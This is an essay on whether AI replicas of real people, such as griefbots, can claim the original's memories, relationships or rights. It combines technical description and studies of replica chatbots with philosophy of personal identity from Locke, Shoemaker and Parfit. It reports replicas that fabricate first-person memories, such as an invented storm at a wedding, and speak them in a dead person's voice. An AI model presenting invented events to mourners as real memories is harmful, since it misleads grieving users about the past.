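# Whether a simulation of a person can claim that person's memories, relationships or rights

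## What a simulation of a person is made from, and what it claims

A replica is a computer system built to speak or act as one particular real person, living or dead, called the original. Replicas are also called digital duplicates, digital twins or generative ghosts, and a replica of a dead person that serves mourners is often called a griefbot or deadbot. Most current replicas run on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Many produce sentences such as "I remember our wedding", although it was the original who attended the wedding. This leaves open whether a replica can truly claim the original's memories, relationships and legal rights, and how it should indicate that the life history it describes is someone else's.

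Griefbots are about ten years old. One early example in Spitale and Germani's *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) is the chatbot that Eugenia Kuyda made in 2016 from the text messages of a friend, Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident. Around the same time, the journalist James Vlahos built a "Dadbot" to preserve his terminally ill father's stories, and it later grew into a commercial service, HereAfter AI. Startups now build griefbots from emails, photographs and voice recordings, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* (July 2026). Many mourners use general-purpose chatbots instead. Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a simulated dead person for a month or more, and 17 had used one such chatbot, Doubao.

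### Kinds of replica

The replica furthest from its original is an avatar with the person's face and voice that reads a script someone else wrote. The Chinese company SenseTime had a digital clone of its founder, Tang Xiao'ou, give a speech some months after his death. In 2025 the family of Christopher Pelkey, who was killed in a road-rage incident in Arizona, made an AI video in which his likeness addressed the court at the sentencing. If such an avatar says "I remember", the words are the scriptwriter's, and the question of whose memory it is hardly comes up, as with an actor.

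A language model with a life story in its instructions comes somewhat closer. Whoever sets up the replica leaves the model itself unchanged. They write down who the person was and how they talked, put that text before the conversation, and tell the model to answer as that person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this for 1,052 living adults in the United States. An automated voice interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours, and the researchers put the transcript, 6,491 words on average, into the model's prompt with an instruction to imitate the speaker.

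The life story in that study came from the original, but a griefbot's usually comes from a mourner. One of Li and Lan's interviewees typed in a timeline of how she and her boyfriend had met and fallen in love. Another told the chatbot about her grandmother's warm memories and illnesses but left out anything she considered shameful to the family. A replica made this way starts from someone else's account of the original and lacks whatever that person left out.

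Ten years of messages make an unwieldy prompt, so other replicas search an archive for passages that bear on the user's question and give only those to the language model, which then writes a reply. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Playback also involves a search, but it plays the person's own recordings instead of generating new text. Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025), in *Synthetic afterlives*, tried four commercial services on their own recordings and messages, for about two days each. HereAfter and Almaya used playback. Seance AI and You, Only Virtual generated new text, and the two researchers report that the output would sometimes "entirely fabricate a 'memory'". Playback is the simplest of these technologies, but it is the only one in which "I remember" is reliably something the original person said.

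A developer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the original's messages. This changes the numerical weights inside the model, or adds a small set of new ones, so that it becomes more likely to use the original's turns of phrase. The evidence suggests that fine-tuning captures a person's style more than the content of their life. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several replicas of one volunteer from 72,652 private messages, sent over about ten years, and had acquaintances judge the answers. Fine-tuning helped mainly with everyday chat, where tone and brevity count, while lookup helped mainly with opinions and preferences. Combining the two methods worked best. When asked about films, the fine-tuned replica gave a short, casual answer about mysteries and science fiction, while the lookup version named *The Lord of the Rings* in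 wording that sounded less like a particular person.

All the replicas in use so far, apart from the purely scripted ones, are record-based, meaning that their makers work from traces such as messages, interviews, photographs and recordings. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) write in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* that such systems can reproduce "aspects or signs" of a person's psychology, values and style. A message is one such sign, written on one occasion for one reader, and it leaves out nearly everything else that was on its author's mind.

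An upload is a hypothetical replica that copies the structure and working of the original's brain. Nobody has made one of a human being. A record-based replica starts from records that the original's memory helped to produce, whereas an upload, if it worked at all, would start from whatever produced them, so it might preserve the memory of a wedding that the original never wrote about.

### From stored messages to "I remember"

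In an invented example, a widower commissions a replica of his late wife, Marta, from ten years of her messages. The builders fine-tune a language model on the messages and add a lookup system. When he types, "Do you remember our wedding?", the reply begins, "I remember the storm on our wedding day." Marta wrote about the wedding several times in her messages, but the only weather she ever mentioned was rain.

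Before he types anything, the company's servers hold three things: a language model, an archive of Marta's messages, and a short instruction such as "You are Marta. Answer your husband in the first person." The model's weights come from a vast amount of other people's writing, including wedding stories, and have been adjusted slightly towards Marta's phrasing. None of the three is a record of the day as she saw and heard it.

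The system searches the messages for those closest in meaning to his question. It has already converted each message into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. It now converts the question the same way and compares it with each message by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. Guo and colleagues kept the five best matches and discarded any below 0.35. Suppose that for Marta the search finds an anniversary message: "Nine years today. All that rain!"

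The system then pastes the instruction, the messages it found and the question into a single text, and the model continues that text one word at a time (strictly, one fragment of a word at a time). At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word,

$$p(w_t \mid I, M, q, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $I$ stands for the instruction, $M$ for the retrieved messages, $q$ for the question and $w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}$ for the words of the reply so far. Typically the software draws one word in a weighted lottery, adds it to the reply and repeats the calculation.

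"I remember" is a likely opening because the model is instructed to write in the first person and because people who get a question like that tend to answer in those words. The phrase could appear just as easily if the search had found nothing. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 descriptions that 16 participants had supplied of someone they had lost, and ran two versions for each participant. When told to answer as the dead person, GPT-4 gave replies like "I remember when we went to the beach together". When told to describe that person, it gave replies like "She loved going to the beach with you". Both versions drew on the mourner's description, and the instruction in the prompt determined whether it was presented as a memory.

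The simulation produces "the storm" in the same way. After "I remember the", the anniversary message makes "rain" and related words probable, and the many wedding stories make the more dramatic "storm" somewhat more likely. Another run might well have produced "rain". The formula has no term for whether a word is based on a record, so a detail from the archive and one that merely fits look alike in the output.

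Few people have records of their lives complete enough to measure how often this happens. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) used the records of her own life. Chatbots had drafted 366 first-person entries about her life for a page-a-day book, working from a template, two sample days and a daily quotation. An AI auditor compared the central scene of each entry with her memoirs, talks and other documents. It could corroborate 12 of the scenes. Another 227 included real people, employers or places but described events the records didn't support, 108 had no connection to the records, and 19 contradicted them.

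Those chatbots did not have her archive, so Renze also tested something closer to Marta's replica. A newer model was given relevant excerpts from the records, told to use only what they supported, and asked to write 60 of the days again. Ten of the 60 scenes proved accurate when checked, compared with none when the same model worked without the excerpts.

These figures describe one person's life, that person ran the study, and AI systems assigned nearly all the verdicts. They also measure how often no support was found for a scene, which is a weaker finding than falsehood because many real events leave no record. The raters agreed well on whether a scene was supported, but much less on how an unsupported one had failed. One entry had Renze working 80-hour weeks at the software company Evernote. She did work there, but the 80-hour figure appears nowhere. Marta's storm is also an unsupported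 detail in an account of a real occasion. Renze's evidence suggests that lookup reduces such details but doesn't eliminate them.

In practice, a mourner may be unable to tell whether a chatbot's account of the past is true. One woman in Li and Lan's study showed an old photograph to the chatbot that played her grandmother. It replied that the day had been very windy, and that the girl had refused her scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman did not remember this, and could not tell whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had made it up. The Oxford philosopher Helena Ward calls the underlying problem "boundary conflation". SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) summarises her argument that some of a griefbot's output echoes what the person wrote, some extrapolates from it and some is pure invention, and all of it reaches the user in the same voice.

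Marta's sentence can be divided in the same way. Her marriage to this man and the rain are on record. It is a fair inference that she would have thought of the weather when he asked, since she brought it up herself on an anniversary. The storm is made up. It may be called a fabricated memory, meaning a life event that a system states and that no record of the original supports. If the widower did recall thunder over the church, the sentence would be true only by luck, because nothing of Marta's would have led to it.

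It is also not enough for a claimed memory to match a fact on record. If the widower had typed in, while setting up the replica, that he nearly lost the ring that morning and never told Marta, the replica might then produce "I remember you nearly lost the ring". The event is real and well documented, but Marta never knew about it. Developers of role-playing chatbots already know this fault from fictional characters. *CHARM* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, treats a character's use of facts that the model has but the character should not know as a form of "character hallucination". *Staying In Character* (2026) includes a test of 4,386 questions in which a character has to answer what it could know and refuse what lies outside its perspective. A replica of a real person should be held to the same limits, but this is harder for its builders because they have no novel that lays out what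 Marta knew.

### Memories, a husband and a house

The word "I" in the sentence does not fit the sorting. No message in the archive could confirm or refute it, because it refers to the speaker and not the wedding. If the replica keeps speaking in the first person, it may make three claims that sound like one: "these are my memories", "you are my husband" and "this house is mine".

"These are my memories" is a claim about how the speaker is connected to past events. In the ordinary sense, a person remembers a wedding only if they were there and their present recollection comes from having been there. Some philosophers use a looser notion, quasi-memory, which does not require the rememberer and the witness to be the same person. A record-based replica has trouble meeting even that standard, because what it holds comes from Marta's descriptions of her day. Its life story is a borrowed biography,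 a set of events that it presents as its own although someone else lived them.

"You are my husband" describes a relationship between two parties. Part of it is a legal status, which death ordinarily ends. The rest is a shared history, together with affection and obligations that run in both directions. The widower can keep up his side for as long as he likes. How accurately the replica describes the church does not determine whether anything on the other side can reciprocate, or whether a copy would inherit the history or only know about it.

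"This house is mine" is a legal claim. To be true, it requires the speaker to have valid title and to be a legal person, meaning one that can hold rights and duties, and so can own property or sue. Remembering the house is neither necessary nor sufficient. A company can own a house even though it has no memories, and a former owner has no right to enter just because they remember living there.

Memories, relationships and rights can also be separated in ordinary life, though people seldom have reason to notice. If Marta had lived and developed severe amnesia, she would have forgotten the wedding but kept both her husband and the house. If she had divorced, she would still have remembered the wedding. For most people the three stay together because they all belong to one living human being, which is no longer true in the case of a replica.

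Suppose someone managed to upload Marta, and the upload could recall details of the wedding that she had never written down. Its claim to her memories would be about as strong as any replica's could be, although a critic could still object that it began to exist on the day of the copying. It would not own the house, which would have gone to her heirs when she died. A legislature could allow record-based replicas to hold property, as it allows companies to, but that would not make a replica's statement "I remember the storm" any truer. The widower could keep talking to the replica every evening, knowing what it is, and value those conversations a great deal, without settling whether he is still married.

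## Thought experiments on remembering another person's past

The claim "these are my memories" has a long history in philosophy. In the late seventeenth century, John Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself "the same thinking thing, in different times and places". On his view, a man of sixty is the same person as a certain schoolboy because his consciousness reaches back to what the schoolboy did. Schechtman (2024), in *Personal identity and mental time travel*, points out that Locke never quite wrote that memory makes someone the same person. But Thomas Reid, an early critic, could not see what "consciousness" of a past experience could mean except memory, and one standard reading of Locke has followed him.

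On that reading, only the woman who married Marta's husband can truly remember marrying him. If Marta's replica is right to say "I remember marrying him", then the replica is that woman.

But people can be wrong about what they remember. Schechtman imagines sincerely claiming to remember leading the Norman army at the Battle of Hastings. Most listeners would say that she only thought she remembered it, because she is not William the Conqueror. This is a problem for Locke's followers, who wanted real memory to explain what makes someone the same person. To tell real memory from delusion, they must already know who is the same person. Bishop Joseph Butler raised this objection in 1736, writing that "consciousness of personal identity presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity". Reid, too, treated memory as evidence of identity. In a passage quoted in Roache's *Memory and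 Mineness in Personal Identity*, he wrote that his memory testified that a past deed "was done by me who now remember it".

The same circularity makes it hard to assess a replica. If only Marta can, by definition, remember Marta's wedding, then rejecting the replica's claim to remember it assumes that the replica is not Marta, which may be the point in dispute. An upload that could describe every guest would fail for the same reason as a chatbot that had invented them. Hamilton, in *Memory and self-consciousness (2)*, describes a dilemma. If a definition of remembering allows the rememberer and the witness to be different people, then remembering an experience does not guarantee having been the one who had it. If the definition rules that out, it already assumes an account of identity. Anyone trying to define a person faces this dilemma, but someone testing a replica can use the looser definition,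 provided that it is strict about everything else.

### Memory without the same person

Shoemaker (1970) worked out such a definition in *Persons and Their Pasts*. He began with what he called the previous awareness condition, under which a person remembers an event only if that same person experienced it, or knew of it in some other direct way, when it happened. Many people who were nowhere near Dallas say they remember Kennedy's assassination. Shoemaker answered that they remember hearing about it.

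Shoemaker also noticed a kind of mistake that people can make when remembering others but generally can't make when remembering themselves. Suppose a man says from memory, "John shouted that Johnson should be impeached." He may recall the scene perfectly and still be wrong if the man who shouted was John's double. If he says from memory, "I shouted that Johnson should be impeached," he may have misremembered the whole incident, but he can't remember it accurately and be wrong only about who shouted. Shoemaker called this immunity to error through misidentification. Not every memory has this immunity, since a man who remembers seeing himself blush in a mirror may have seen his identical twin.

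Shoemaker then described quasi-memory, which is like memory except that the rememberer need not have witnessed the event. A person quasi-remembers an event if they have the kind of knowledge of it that memory gives and someone, not necessarily them, was aware of it at the time. Ordinary remembering is a special case of quasi-remembering and, as far as anyone knows, the only one that has ever occurred.

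This notion is still narrow. Shoemaker excluded knowledge inferred from present evidence, such as diaries, photographs and rock strata. He also required the rememberer's present state of mind to correspond to a past state in which someone perceived the event or was otherwise aware of it. A memory of firing a gun has to correspond to a different past state from a memory of watching someone else fire it.

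Quasi-memory does not protect the use of "I" from error. A person could quasi-remember an action "from the inside", as the one who did it, have every detail right, and still be wrong to say "I did it". Roache (2006) explains in *A defence of quasi-memory* that from a quasi-memory of doing something, I can infer that somebody did it, but whether it was me is a further question.

At first Shoemaker required only that a quasi-memory match some past experience, but he showed that people could learn little from a match alone. Someone might quasi-remember a stone rolling from the top of a hill to the bottom. One witness might have seen a stone roll halfway down a hill, and another might have seen a different stone roll down the lower half of a different hill. Each half of the quasi-memory would match what a witness saw, even though no stone had rolled all the way down. The storm at Marta's wedding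 is a similar composite of her rain and other people's storms. Shoemaker therefore also required that the past experience cause the quasi-memory in an appropriate way.

### The right kind of cause

To explain what "appropriate" means, Shoemaker drew on the causal theory of memory that the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher had published in 1966. Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote its three conditions. Someone who remembers a thing must represent it now, within certain limits of accuracy. They must have observed it or, if it was something private such as an itch, had it themselves. Their experience of it must have produced a state or series of states in them that in turn helps produce the present representation. Philosophers call that lasting state a memory trace.

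Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, illustrate the purpose of the causal condition with a character, Roger, who goes to a magic show and later loses all memory of his past in an accident. In one version, he then begins to make up stories, and one happens to match the show in every detail. Although he was there and his account is accurate, he is imagining it. In another version, he told his friend Lane about the show before the accident, and Lane now tells him about it. The show is then a cause of what Roger says, through Lane, but Roger has relearned the event rather than remembered it, because his account doesn't draw on any trace of his own experience. If he still had such a trace, he could remember the show even with heavy prompting from Lane.

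The location of the trace matters less. Martin and Deutscher imagined a student who burns chemical formulae into his palm with a hot needle and reads them by touch in the examination. The causal chain never leaves his body, but he remembers only what he inscribed on his palm, not what he read in the textbook. They also imagined creatures who each receive a factory-made metal box at birth and can remember nothing when separated from it. While connected to the box, they remember as people do, without asking it questions, and Martin and Deutscher saw no reason to deny that this was remembering.

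Martin and Deutscher also required the trace to be a "structural analogue" of the experience, somewhat as the structure of a record's groove corresponds to the music. Michaelian and Robins drop this requirement because it depends on a disputed theory of how minds represent things. They still require the trace to be a distinct state, to have its own causal history, and to carry content about that particular experience.

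### Jane and Paul in Venice

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, put these ideas into a definition. I have an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if I seem to remember having it, someone did have it, and my apparent memory causally depends on that experience in the right way. He then imagined surgeons who can copy a memory trace from one brain into another.

In his story, Jane agrees to receive copies of some of Paul's memory traces. When she regains consciousness, she seems to remember walking across a marble-paved square, hearing pigeons and gulls, and looking over green water at a white church against a dark thundercloud. She recognises the church from photographs as San Giorgio in Venice. She has never been to Italy, but Paul often goes there. She also seems to remember a fork of lightning that struck both the church's bell tower and the red funnel of a passing tugboat. When she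 asks Paul, he remembers it too, and he has kept the newspaper that reported it.

Parfit concluded that Jane should not dismiss her new memories as delusions. She knows, from the inside, part of what it was like to be Paul that day. Some of the memories could hardly be her own, such as one of shaving "her" beard with Paul's face in the mirror. But she might also vividly recall hearing a tune and have no idea whether she or Paul had heard it.

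To learn anything about Paul from these memories, Jane has to know roughly how she got them. People with ordinary memories don't need to know this, because they can take it for granted that what they remember happened to them. Jane can't, so she has to combine what she remembers with a fact about the surgery. The widower needs similar information about the replica's sentences, and the sentences don't contain it.

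Jane does not become Paul by acquiring a few of his memories. Shoemaker considered a world in which blood stores memories, so that a transfusion gives the patient a few of the donor's. He compared the transfusion to a small tributary joining a river, with the patient's own past still the main stream.

### Testing an upload, an archive and an invention

Together these conditions make a test for any sentence about a past event that begins "I remember":

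1. Did the event happen, more or less as the speaker describes it?
2. Was somebody aware of it at the time, in the way the sentence implies?
3. Does the speaker know of it without working it out from diaries, photographs or similar evidence?
4. Did that person's experience leave a trace that now helps to produce the sentence?
5. Was that person the speaker?

If all five answers are yes, the speaker has an ordinary memory. If only the last answer is no, the speaker has a quasi-memory. Parfit's definition also requires the speaker to *seem* to remember, and it is an open question whether anything seems any way to a language model. If nothing does, a record-based replica has no quasi-memories, whatever its causal history. The test is still useful because it shows what else the replica would lack even if things did seem some way to it.

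A successful upload of Marta would have a causal link to her wedding, because the scan would copy the traces that the wedding left in her brain, much as the surgeons copied Paul's. Shoemaker illustrated this kind of link with Brownson, a man who has Brown's brain in Robinson's body. If Brown's life had gone differently, Brownson would now seem to remember different things, and Shoemaker took that dependence as a sign of causation. What the upload seemed to remember would depend on Marta's life in the same way, even for events she never mentioned to anyone. If she had dropped her bouquet on the church steps, the upload would probably recall dropping it.

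A critic could object that scanning is not the normal cause of a memory. Parfit distinguished a narrow view, which requires the normal cause, from wider views that accept any reliable cause or any cause at all. He gave the analogy of artificial eyes that send the usual signals down the optic nerve. Someone might refuse to call the result "seeing", but what the patient had would be just as good. Likewise, the upload's quasi-memories are arguably as good as ordinary memories if the copying is reliable.

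The only remaining question is whether the upload was Marta, which belongs with the arguments about surviving as a copy. Shoemaker's condition for saying that it was is that the causal chain from the experience to the memory has not branched. So if a company started a second upload from the same scan, neither could claim on that ground to be Marta, although their quasi-memories would be unaffected. Shoemaker thought that "remember" might have a weak sense, which fits both copies, and a strong sense, which also requires identity. Uploads would give people a practical reason to choose between these senses. Shoemaker wrote that they had never had one, because such branching does not happen.

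The record-based replica that searches Marta's messages fails much earlier. Suppose it says "I remember the rain". It did rain, and Marta was aware of it. The sentence also passes a simple version of the Brownson check, since if the day had been dry, Marta would not have written "All that rain!" and the replica would probably not have mentioned rain. But the replica's information about the rain comes from a message, and messages belong with the diaries and photographs that Shoemaker excluded for a reason unrelated to accuracy. A historian who works from a diary may know more about a wedding than the bride remembers, but still does not remember it.

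The story of the near-lost ring, which the widower typed in and Marta never knew about, gives a different result. He was aware of the event, so it meets Shoemaker's weaker condition that somebody was aware of it. But even if the replica could have quasi-memories, this one would be of his experience, and the replica would be describing his own panic to him in his wife's voice.

If there was no storm, the fabricated sentence about it is false. If there was one, the sentence is true only by coincidence, like Roger's invented story that happened to fit the magic show.

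### Whether training leaves a trace

Fine-tuning makes the verdict on record-based replicas less obvious, because a fine-tuned model no longer has to consult Marta's messages.

Training arguably leaves a memory trace in the model's weights. Marta's experience caused her message, the message altered the weights, and that lasting change helps produce the model's answer. The model answers without looking anything up, just as Martin and Deutscher's creatures do not question their boxes. Sutton and Windhorst add the philosopher Andy Clark's argument that a person with early Alzheimer's disease might remember by means of a notebook if using it had become automatic. The trace may also be partial. Deutscher (2017), in *Memory*, writes that people remember to the extent that they retain a structural analogue of "some aspect of an event", and the rain is an aspect of the wedding.

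No part of the model belongs to the wedding alone, since thousands of other messages adjusted the same weights. This may not be a problem, because human memories could overlap in a similar way. According to critics whom Langland-Hassan discusses in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, many past experiences can shape a single human memory trace. Schechtman describes a near-consensus among memory researchers that people reconstruct past episodes and seldom reproduce them exactly. Details can change when the brain first stores an experience, and again each time someone recalls it. After nine anniversaries, a good deal of Marta's own memory of the wedding may have come from her accounts of it.

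The first objection is that remembering an event requires a memory trace of the event itself. Suppose that Lane never went to the magic show, but Roger told him about it one evening. Lane may have an excellent memory trace of that evening, and he can pass the story on for years without checking any notes, but he still doesn't remember the show. A fine-tuned replica is in the same position. Marta's text changed its weights, so it could have at most a trace of her messages.

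A second argument is that people who remember an event can often recall more when asked. In Martin and Deutscher's words, they can "begin to search and wait for more to return", whereas the student with the burnt palm can give back only what he inscribed. Suppose the widower asks what colour the umbrella was, and Marta's messages never mentioned an umbrella. In life she might have remembered after a moment's thought. The replica will probably name a colour, but nothing about that day can have guided the choice. If the widower had withheld from the replica a diary in which Marta described the umbrella, he could check the answers against it. An upload might agree with the diary on many such details, while a model trained only on the messages could do so by luck or by inference from her known tastes.

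It is also doubtful that the weights meet Michaelian and Robins' requirement that a trace be a distinct state with content about one particular experience. Fine-tuning helped Guo and colleagues' replicas mainly in everyday chat, and a model can learn how someone writes without retaining any particular experience of theirs. This argument is weaker than the other two, since a model might well memorise a striking message, and human traces may not be very distinct either.

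A defender of the replica can reply that an upload is also built from a record, the file that the scanner produces, so if a brain scan may carry memories, a photograph or ten years of messages may too. But the scan would copy the state from which Marta herself would have remembered, and the upload would run on that state without reading it as evidence. Even if she had worn a camera and a microphone all her life, the recordings would preserve much of what reached her eyes and ears but leave out what she noticed and what she made of it.

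Schechtman also explains the view of Kourken Michaelian, who thinks that remembering is a kind of imagining and requires no causal link to the event. On his theory, a representation of an episode counts as a memory if it comes from a properly functioning system that is aiming to represent an event from one's personal past, no matter when the information in it was acquired. This theory still poses two problems for replicas. Training gives a language model a tendency to continue text plausibly, which is different from representing the past accurately. The wedding is also in Marta's personal past, so the replica would have to show that her past was its own.

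The case against is stronger. Any trace that fine-tuning leaves is of Marta's writing, so it would make the replica more like someone who knows her letters by heart than someone who was at the church.

### Whether a memory can leave the life it came from

Some philosophers doubt that Jane's surgeons could give her what Parfit described. Marya Schechtman argues that what a memory means depends partly on the rest of the person's mind, so some of its content must be lost when it is copied into a different one. Paul might see San Giorgio as the familiar end of a walk he takes every year. Jane has no such habit, so the same church would startle her. If so, she has some of Paul's images but does not know what it was like to be him that day.

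Bernecker (2011), in *Further thoughts on memory*, calls this position constitutive holism and partly agrees with it. He accepts that some memories do not survive being transferred to another person. For example, "I saw the lightning" was true when Paul thought it but is false when Jane does. But he thinks memories of the outside world that make no reference to the person remembering, such as a memory that lightning struck the tower, could pass from one person to another. Schechtman (2011), in *Memory and identity*, replies that Bernecker has picked the wrong memories. Some memories may well be independent of identity, but he has not shown this for the autobiographical memories of experiences that philosophers use to define a person. Bernecker answers with the case of R.B., a patient who for some months after a head injury could recall his own past without feeling that it was his.

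Schechtman also raises what she calls an engineering version of the objection. If the brain stores many memories in the strengths of one shared set of connections, surgeons could not extract the memory of the afternoon in Venice on its own. This is a serious problem for Jane's operation, but much less of one for an upload, which would copy all the connections together. The argument about lost meaning is also weaker for an upload, because a complete copy would include the mind that gave the memory its meaning.

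The argument from meaning is strongest, however, against replicas built from a person's records. "All that rain!" might be a complaint, or a joke the couple had shared for nine years. Marta's husband may know which, because he shared her life when she wrote it. The model relates the phrase to millions of other people's sentences about rain and weddings, and it can recover the joke only if she explained it somewhere in writing.

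David Wiggins and John McDowell object more fundamentally that people can understand quasi-memory only by starting from ordinary memory, in which the rememberer was there. McDowell concludes that the newer accounts of personal identity are still open to Butler's charge of circularity. Buford (2009) disputes this in *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* by distinguishing two kinds of immunity to misidentification. Parfit had already given a simpler answer, that a memory may come to Jane in the first person, as if she had been in the square, but she can withhold the separate belief that she was there. Roache defends quasi-memory along similar lines, arguing that it separates the concept of memory from that of personal identity, so philosophers can first describe the link to a past experience and then ask whose experience it was.

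Tyler Burge has also argued that quasi-memory cannot answer Butler. On his account, memory needs thoughts about oneself *as* oneself. Shoemaker replied with imaginary creatures who are psychologically just like human beings, except that each splits in two at twenty-one and only one half is allowed to live. The survivor carries on with the plans and apparent memories of the one who split. Shoemaker argued that these creatures could manage just as well with a slightly different kind of thought, one that refers to the whole sequence of lives rather than to a single life. He added that philosophers can also answer Butler without quasi-memory, by defining mental states together with the survival of whoever has them, as a "package deal".

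Shoemaker's creatures show that first-person memory could work across a change of person, provided everything else about the mind carried over. An upload might be in that position. A record-based replica isn't, because its makers had only Marta's messages and couldn't carry over her mind. The objections to quasi-memory therefore apply mostly to the upload, and even if every reply to them succeeds, the replies don't support claims to memory by the chatbots people use now.

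### What a replica can truthfully say it remembers

Some uses of "I remember" are still legitimate. In a playback system, "I remember the rain" is Marta's own statement, as true as her memory was when she made it. An upload could say the same thing in Shoemaker's weak sense, and also in the strong sense if the upload turned out to be Marta.

A record-based replica has its own past, which began when its makers switched it on. It might fairly say "I remember that you asked about the wedding yesterday," since it took part in that conversation. Even then, it may be reading a saved transcript, which is closer to consulting a diary than to remembering.

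People also use "remember" for facts. Shoemaker noted that he could remember that Caesar invaded Britain without having been there. In this sense, Marta's replica might say "I remember that it rained at the wedding" and mean only that it has the information. But her husband is unlikely to hear it that way from a system that speaks as his wife. "Marta wrote that it rained" gives him the same fact and its source. The replica could not say the same about the storm, because Marta never wrote about one.

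## Thought experiments on surviving as a copy

If an upload of Marta were Marta, her memories, relationships and rights would be its own. When it said "I remember marrying him," it would be reporting an ordinary memory, because it would be the person who married him, now in a new body. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a person could survive in this way, usually by imagining machines that copy biological bodies.

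Numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing, is easy to confuse with qualitative identity, which means being exactly alike. In *The unimportance of identity*, Parfit gives the example of two white billiard balls, which can be exactly alike and still be two balls. A ball that someone paints red looks different but is still the same ball. The makers of a replica work on likeness, but the strong sense of "remember" requires numerical identity.

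### The teletransporter

Parfit's best-known case is the teletransporter. A scanner on Earth destroys a traveller's body while recording the state of every cell, and a machine on Mars builds a duplicate from new matter. The person who wakes on Mars has the traveller's face, opinions and plans, and seems to remember stepping into the scanner a moment ago. Some people regard this as the fastest way to travel. Others think the traveller has made a terrible mistake, because the person on Mars is only a copy.

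In a second version, the Branch-Line Case, a newer scanner does not destroy the traveller's brain and body. He is talking to his duplicate when he learns that he is about to die. The duplicate tells him not to worry, because the duplicate will look after the traveller's children and write the book he had planned, and their friends may never notice the difference. Parfit (1987), in *A response*, says that the dying man's prospect is "about as good as ordinary survival". Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, explain that Parfit, who later dropped the word "about", had used it to allow for sentimental attachment to one's old body, which they compare to attachment to an old pair of shoes.

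The second version is harder to accept. The dying man is talking to someone else, whose long life seems to do nothing for him. Yet the machine on Mars made the duplicate in the same way in both versions. If the duplicate is not the traveller in the second, it is hard to see how destroying the traveller's body sooner could have made the duplicate the traveller in the first. Parfit thought that whether the duplicate is the traveller matters much less than people suppose, and he argued for this with a different case.

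### One person and two survivors

*Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971) uses a case from the philosopher David Wiggins. Suppose surgeons transplant a man's brain into another body, and the person who wakes has his character and seems to remember his life. Most people would agree that the man has survived. People have survived with half their brains destroyed, so he could presumably survive the transplant of one half even if the other were lost. Now suppose the surgeons transplant each half into a different body, and both operations succeed.

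It would be strange to say that the man has not survived, since either operation would have saved him on its own. As Parfit put it, "How could a double success be a failure?" Nor could he have survived as only one of the two, because nothing favours one over the other. And he can't be numerically identical to both. If $O$ is the original and $A$ and $B$ are the survivors, then

$$O = A \ \text{ and } \ O = B \quad \Rightarrow \quad A = B,$$

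but $A$ and $B$ could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met.

Parfit took seriously the idea that dividing a person's brain between two bodies might leave one person with two bodies and a divided mind. He imagined disconnecting the halves of his brain during a maths exam, trying a different method in each half, and then reuniting them to write out the better answer. That would be one person thinking in two streams for a few minutes. But he thought that if the streams never rejoined and each had its own body, it would become intolerable to deny that there were two people.

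He concluded that the man's relation to each survivor contains everything people care about in survival, although the man is neither of them. In his view, the man has lost his identity by multiplying, and anyone who regards that as death has confused "nought with two".

Psychological continuity links him to each survivor. Parfit defined this in terms of direct links, such as the link between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. Two stages of a life are psychologically *connected* to the extent that direct links hold between them, and *continuous* if an overlapping chain of these links joins them. A woman of ninety who remembers nothing about being nine is still continuous with her nine-year-old self if she remembers being fifty and at fifty remembered being nine. Connectedness comes in degrees and usually weakens with time, whereas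 identity is all or nothing, and nobody can be identical to two people.

Parfit therefore suggested that we speak of X and Y as the same person if they are psychologically continuous and no contemporary of either is also continuous with the other. By this criterion, as by Shoemaker's, a single working upload started after Marta's death would be Marta, but if someone started a second from the same scan, neither would be.

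Parfit took results like this as a reason to stop caring about identity. However, "I remember marrying him" is a claim about identity, at least in the strong sense of "remember". Parfit accepted that if the two survivors agreed that neither was the original, they would have to treat the man's past as something they only quasi-remembered. So even Parfit, who was unusually generous to copies, would have some of them claim less than "I remember".

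### Organisms, souls and closest continuers

Some philosophers hold that a person is a living organism, and others that a person survives only if the same living brain does. These two biological views can have different implications for brain transplants, but not for uploads, since an upload keeps neither the organism nor the brain. On either view, Marta is dead and the upload is someone else, however well it remembers her life.

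Bernard Williams used a story about Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605, to argue that the body matters to identity. Suppose that a man alive today has Fawkes's character and apparent memories. If that makes him Fawkes, it should do the same for two such men, but they can't both be Fawkes. Williams held that we shouldn't affirm an important judgement in one case and deny it in another unless our grounds differ in an important way. Each of the two men has the same psychological claim to be Fawkes as the one man, so Williams concluded that the one man isn't Fawkes either, and that being Fawkes requires his body. Parfit accepted the principle but concluded that both men stand in a relation to Fawkes that is as good as survival. Running several copies at once is ordinary practice with software, so a company could run one replica of Marta for her husband and another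 for her sister at the same time.

Intuitions about particular cases don't clearly favour either side. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (Iglesias, Earp and colleagues, 2024) discusses two examples from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. In one, the army lets a soldier have a duplicate made before a fatal mission and choose which of them will go. McMahan expects most people to send the duplicate. In the other, a Pentagon employee has a minute before a nuclear missile lands, long enough to transmit a blueprint for a duplicate to Alaska. He thinks most people would prefer that to leaving no duplicate. McMahan concluded that self-interested concern follows the physical continuity of the brain. Iglesias and colleagues take the Pentagon case to suggest that a duplicate deserves some of this concern too. The case is weak evidence for that, because the employee might want the duplicate for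 their family's sake rather than their own.

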